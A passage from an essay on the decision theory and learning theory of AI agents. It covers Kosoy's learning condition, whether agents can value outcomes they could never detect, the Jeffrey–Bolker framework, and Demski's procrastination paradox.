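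In the Heaven and Hell problem, suppose the agent's prior gives a probability of 0.6 to the first action leading to Heaven. The prior is a long program, so the agent can't see this number directly, but it can run the program to generate imaginary worlds. If it generates 500, the chance that the first action leads to Heaven in fewer than half of them is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The agent can therefore almost certainly identify the best action according to its prior. It still hasn't learned which world it is in, and by its own beliefs that action has a 40% chance of leading to Hell.

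Kosoy has proposed a design for such an agent with three parts:

- The simulator is a general-purpose computer that runs whatever programs the learner requests and reports the results.
- The learner decides which programs to run, and at the end of training it writes a program for the controller.
- The controller is a second general-purpose computer, connected to the outside world. It runs the learner's program to turn observations into actions.

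During training, the learner interacts only with the simulator. In the example, it would generate the 500 imaginary worlds and then write a program that takes the first action. The controller acts on the world only after training.

For each training time, the learning condition compares the agent's expected loss with that of the best policy it could have used at that training time, keeping its behaviour at shorter training times fixed. Both expected losses combine the agent's prior about physics with a hypothesis about what programs output. The agent learns the hypothesis if its average excess loss, over all training times up to some limit, goes to zero as the limit grows. Kosoy also requires the excess to be small relative to the probability that the agent exists, so an agent can't satisfy the condition merely because it rarely exists.

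The learner may need to choose its experiments at random, so that a worst-case adversary can't single out the cases the learner tests. But random sampling can mislead the learner, and if the universe contains enough copies of the agent, this will probably happen to some of them. The condition therefore allows a small probability of a bad policy.

The condition is a proposed definition, and Kosoy has not proved that an agent can meet it. It assumes that the simulator can run any program, and that it finishes any given halting program quickly compared with a long enough training time. It also assumes that the learner can trust the simulator's reports and that the controller runs its program correctly. The condition applies to each training time separately, so a mistake in one can't count as a trap for the others. It doesn't require the agent to learn anything about programs that never halt.

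Earlier work on the theory has similar gaps. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that the original essay proved no bounds on loss, although the ideas should lead to simple ones. For example, if an experiment reveals which universe the agent is in and sacrifices almost no utility, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Even this requires the agent to trust its memory. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat an agent as responsible for an action only if the universe has also run every earlier stage of the history the agent remembers. This excludes cases where someone has started a simulation of the agent with false memories. They call this definition tentative.

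A practical agent must also learn from far fewer programs than it could run in unlimited time. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests starting from existing methods for identifying an automaton, a simple machine with finitely many states. These methods involve testing the machine on chosen inputs and receiving counterexamples to the current guess. The number of tests and counterexamples needed grows only polynomially with the machine's number of states. The agent isn't given counterexamples directly, but it can look for them by testing its guess on random programs. Whether this approach would work for planning under a realistic prior is an open problem.

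The theory assumes that running programs on the simulator has no side effects that matter. This assumption is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the theory, because an agent of this kind values computations, so a detailed simulation of a suffering child is itself a bad outcome. If the donor's assistant simulated thousands of children with malaria to find the best place for her nets, it might cause more harm by her standards than the nets would prevent. But if it refused to run such simulations, it might never learn which plan is best. Kosoy's condition leaves out the value of what happens inside the simulator. Ogren similarly suggests an agent that doesn't mind what runs on one trusted computer, and notes that an agent can sometimes avoid the problem by using rough estimates instead of full simulations.

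## Whether an agent can reasonably value what it could never detect

An agent that values computations can care about a child it never observes. The donor also cares about children she never observes, but someone could travel to the villages and count the nets. It is harder to say whether an agent can sensibly care about something that it could never check itself, or that nobody could check.

### Demski and Kosoy's exchange

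Demski raised the issue in passing in 2019, while discussing whether agents should learn by predicting their observations or only from rewards. Learning from rewards requires some feedback about utility. Without it, Demski wrote, an agent can judge hypotheses only by their predictions, and has to infer what it can about utility from the hypotheses that survive. The donor could reject a hypothesis that predicts the wrong date for the next receipt, but she would have to keep every hypothesis that predicts the receipts correctly, whatever it implies about the nets. Demski called this a "dire situation for learning theory", though one in which we can still talk about rational agency.

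Kosoy didn't think the situation was dire. Instrumental reward functions describe an agent that can get feedback about its utility by experiment but doesn't get it "all the time for free". They exclude only utilities that no experiment could provide feedback about, such as one that depends on an undetectable Flying Spaghetti Monster, and Kosoy wasn't sure these were interesting to study.

Demski replied that he had been thinking of settings like Savage's, which assume nothing about whether utility is observable. He claimed only that these settings involve a notion of rationality that one can study, not that they were very relevant to the discussion. He also narrowed his original remark, saying that the situation is dire for reinforcement learning rather than for learning theory as a whole.

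Demski is right about Savage's mathematics, since nothing in the axioms requires the person to perceive a consequence. Savage's wording is ambiguous. He suggests calling consequences "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world", which makes them sound like experiences, but the same passage counts the well-being of others among them. Demski's narrower claim is true of reinforcement learning as usually defined, where the agent perceives every reward. Kosoy's regret bound shows that the claim is false for at least some rewards that an experiment can measure. For rewards that no experiment can measure, Kosoy pointed to subjective learnability, in which an AI system learns the reward from its user.

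### Outcomes hidden only from the agent

Suppose the donor leaves money in her will for nets. She will never see the result, but her executor and the field workers can. While she is alive, she can also find out what the programme does with other people's bequests. Her preference guides her choice of bequest, and this evidence is relevant to that choice.

Although the donor does all her calculating in her own head, she can take into account the children she expects to sleep under nets just as well as the pleasure she expects to feel. Some people argue that she must be after an experience, such as the satisfaction of signing the will, because a person's decisions depend only on the state of her mind, so she can choose only between experiences that she anticipates. De Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, replies that this argument confuses the mind that makes the calculation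 with the future mind that the calculation is about.

A reader of de Blanc's essay illustrated this with two pills. A person's best friend is deathly ill. Pill A cures the friend but leaves the person convinced for life that he died. Pill B lets the friend die but makes the person believe that he recovered and moved far away, and causes pleasant hallucinations of talking to him. Most people would presumably choose pill A. The outcome is hidden only from the person choosing, because the friend knows he is alive if he is cured. The person also knows what both pills do before choosing.

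Another reader defended the view that only experiences count. On this account, a person makes a sacrifice because she enjoys thinking of herself as someone who would, or couldn't bear to see herself otherwise. That may be part of the explanation, but it is hard to see why choosing pill B would damage her view of herself unless she thought her friend's survival mattered.

A third reader objected that sense data are all an agent ever has, so its utility function can take only sense data as inputs. The agent's estimates can indeed take only sense data as inputs. The person with the pills chooses based on what she has observed so far, but that doesn't mean she values what she will observe later. If she wanted to maximise her later estimate of her friend's health, she would take pill B.

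Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks whether we would plug into a machine for life if it could give us any experiences we wanted. Inside, we would believe it was all real. Nozick thinks we would refuse, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience. His 1989 version says that few parents would want their child to have a happy life that depended on deceptions the child never detected, with friends who only pretended to admire the child's work and a partner who was secretly unfaithful. In both cases other people know the truth. In the machine case, the preference also guides a choice, because the person decides before entering the machine.

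Nozick's argument relies on readers sharing his reaction. He asks those who would plug in whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they changed their minds only because they already believed that nothing but experience could matter. The thought experiment can show that many people have preferences about more than their experiences, but not that someone who is happy to plug in has made a mistake.

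Nozick sets aside whether we could know that we aren't already in such a machine. If the machine were good enough, we couldn't detect it by any experiment from inside. The possibility could still affect what the donor should do. Suppose her gift is worth 1 if the children are real and 0 if she is in the machine, while keeping the money is worth 0.3 either way, because she would enjoy spending it. If $q$ is her probability of being in the machine, she should give when $1-q > 0.3$, or $q < 0.7$. Her observations can't change $q$, so the decision depends on her prior. If spending the money were also worthless in the machine, she would compare $1-q$ with $0.3(1-q)$ and give unless she was certain of being in the machine.

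### Beyond the reach of any signal

Some things that can't be observed now could be observed later. *Numerical coincidences and 'tuning' in cosmology* points out that nobody would exclude a galaxy from science because present telescopes are too weak to show it. Even a perfect telescope can't see beyond the particle horizon, since light from further away hasn't had time to reach us. If the expansion of the universe were slowing down, our remote descendants would see more galaxies than we can. The paper suggests that waiting billions of years for a test differs only in degree from waiting decades.

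Other events will never be visible to us. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the event horizon as the distance that light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Light from galaxies at our event horizon reaches us stretched to about 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. We see the light they gave off long ago but will never see them as they are today.

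No experiment here could detect what is happening in those galaxies now, although anyone living there could. A preference about it normally guides no choice, but this is because we can't affect what happens there, not because we can't detect it. A signal we send today will never arrive. Those events therefore contribute the same amount to our utility whichever action we take, like the drought that struck wherever the donor sent her net.

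We could affect some events that we will never detect. Suppose our descendants launch a ship towards a galaxy that will later pass out of contact. They can decide whether to load medicine for the colonists, and they can reasonably care about that even though no news will ever come back. Before the launch, they can test the medicine on Earth. A semi-instrumental reward, which may depend on the agent's history as well as on possible experiments, could be higher if they load a medicine that works in such tests. It couldn't depend on whether the medicine also works for the colonists, because no experiment on Earth would reveal that. The senders have to assume that the medicine will work for the colonists as it does on Earth.

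### Beauty that nobody sees

The philosopher G. E. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. Most unseen beauty is less isolated than Moore's worlds. Anyone could walk into an unvisited valley and look, so an instrumental reward can count the valley's beauty even if nobody ever goes.

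A preference like Moore's can guide a choice if the person choosing can affect what exists and knows what each action would do. For example, a person who is about to seal a cave forever can leave the crystals inside intact or smash them. She can see that they are beautiful and expects them to stay that way. The hypothesis that crystals crumble as soon as nobody can look at them fits all her observations equally well, but she rejects it because it adds a needless complication. Her belief about the sealed cave thus extends what she has learned about caves that people can enter, and it depends partly on her prior.

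She can't do the same for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. She has never observed what pleases it, and simplicity doesn't favour one offering over another. Someone who cares about the monster can still choose consistently, as the agent in Kosoy's POMDP should always take $a_+$ if its prior favours $T_+$. Consistency is enough for Savage's kind of rationality. But nothing the agent has learned elsewhere helps it choose, so Kosoy has good reason to leave such preferences out of a theory of learning. The cave and the ship are harder to leave out, because there the agent relies on a great deal it has learned.

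In a 2020 discussion, Demski suggested that people might value beautiful things whether or not anyone observes them. Kosoy objected to the meaning of this preference more than to the lack of an observer, since it is unclear what counts as a "thing" and what it means for one to "exist". Kosoy could make sense of valuing wild nature, if the utility function is defined using nature as a concept, or of wanting certain computations to have beautiful outputs.

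### Desirability without complete worlds

That discussion followed Demski's (2020) essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, which criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a rational agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, its utility function assigns a number to each configuration, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy. Demski would start instead with whatever the agent can think about, so that tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks.

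The mathematics comes from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, who developed it in the 1960s. Savage separates states, acts and outcomes. Jeffrey uses only propositions, such as "the net is in use" or "I send the net north", and gives each one both a probability and a desirability. For any propositions $E$ and $A$, the desirabilities must satisfy the averaging formula

$$U(E)=\frac{U(E\wedge A)\,P(E\wedge A)+U(E\wedge\neg A)\,P(E\wedge\neg A)}{P(E)}$$

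Let $E$ be "I send the net north" and $A$ be "northern families use their nets". Suppose the donor thinks she is equally likely to send the net north or south, and gives a probability of 0.3 to $E$ with $A$ and 0.2 to $E$ without $A$. If these outcomes are worth 1 and 0, sending the net north is worth $(1\times0.3+0\times0.2)/0.5=0.6$, as in Savage's calculation.

She can divide the possibilities further. Perhaps a used net is worth 4 if the child would otherwise have caught malaria, which has a probability of ¼, and 0 if not. The first case and $E$ have a joint probability of 0.075, and $4\times0.075/0.5$ is again 0.6. She never has to describe the whole universe, and the theory doesn't assume that such a description exists. It also doesn't require her to observe whether a proposition is true, so it lets her value undetectable things as freely as Savage's theory does.

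*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends Jeffrey's framework on the grounds that Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones such as a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions that it considers possible.

The framework also has a drawback that matters for undetectable facts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an agent's preferences no longer determine its probabilities. Suppose two donors care only about whether a certain net is in use, and value every proposition at the probability of use given that proposition. The first starts at 40% and the second at 64%, but they agree on how likely any piece of news would be if the net were in use, and if it weren't. Whatever the news, the second donor's odds of use are then 8/3 times the first's,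 so the two rank all propositions in the same order. They have the same preferences, but only the second thinks the net is probably in use. If no observation can settle the matter either, an observer can't tell from their evidence or their preferences who believes what. Adding axioms about which propositions the agent finds more probable can remove the ambiguity.

Kosoy accepts that an agent shouldn't need a utility function over quarks. In a review of Demski's essay, Kosoy argues that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework isn't sufficient to avoid one, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how observations change their desirability, and nobody has proved that an agent built this way would perform well. Kosoy also argues that the framework isn't necessary, since infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids the same problem while keeping a utility function, though this creates other difficulties.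 Kosoy's reply shows that Demski's argument doesn't rule out utility functions in general, but not that an agent must have one. Demski later agreed that he had argued only for a plausibly more useful alternative to one specific view.

### A button that may never be pressed

Demski's main example is the procrastination paradox. An agent gets 10 for pressing a button, on whatever day it does so, and −10 if it never does. One can write each possible future as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day. A program that calculates the utility can stop as soon as it finds a 1. If the string contains only zeros, the program has to keep searching, because no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1. The utility function is therefore not computable. It is also discontinuous, because a future with a press on day one million is identical for the first 999,999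 days to a future with no press, but is worth 20 more. No experiment that is sure to end can measure this utility, so it isn't an instrumental reward.

The agent can still work with expected values. In Demski's example, it starts with a probability of ½ that it will never press the button, ¼ that it will press on day 1, ⅛ on day 2 and so on. Bayes's rule then gives the following:

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
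|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent should press it at once.

The problem is harder if waiting has some benefit. Suppose pressing the button on day $t$ is worth $10-1/t$. An agent that is sure every evening that it will press the button tomorrow will wait forever, always expecting nearly 10, and end up with −10. Demski's preferred approach is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which traders make money by exploiting inconsistent prices, which makes the prices more consistent over time. But it doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no computation can settle, such as whether an arbitrary program ever halts. The belief "I will press it eventually" is coherent,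 and no day's events refute it, so an agent that uses logical induction might wait forever. Demski suggests that people could correct such an AI system by telling it to press the button now.

Kosoy objects that when a utility function is discontinuous, there may be no optimal policy. The bonus for waiting has none, because pressing on any day is worse than pressing a day later, and never pressing is worst. Savage gives a similar example, in which a person may choose any income below $100,000, and warns against setting up infinite sets of options carelessly. Demski proposes aiming for a bound on the loss instead of an optimum. For example, pressing on day 100 yields 9.99, which is within 0.01 of the unattainable 10. Regret can't be defined by comparison with the best policy when there isn't one, but Kosoy's objection doesn't show that the preference is irrational, since some policies are clearly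 better than others. Demski offers the bounded loss as an intuition and doesn't prove that a learner could achieve it.

Kosoy's other objection is that expected values may be uncomputable too. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random by tossing a coin for each bit, and a machine presses the button on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. The agent can calculate the probability of a press within any given number of days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed equals the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. The agent can raise its lower bound on this probability by running more programs for longer, but it can't tell in general how far the bound is from the true value.

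This refutes the idea that replacing utilities with expected values always makes them computable, but leaves open whether an agent needs the exact number. In a comment on his essay, Demski rejects countable additivity because an agent can't check infinitely many beliefs. Under that rule, the probability that the button is ever pressed must equal the sum of the probabilities for the separate days. Without it, the agent may give "the button is ever pressed" any probability at least as high as all its lower bounds. It could choose 1, which is easy to compute and which no observation would contradict. The agent would then expect the full 10 from leaving the button to the machine, and would turn down a guaranteed 9, however unlikely the program was to halt.
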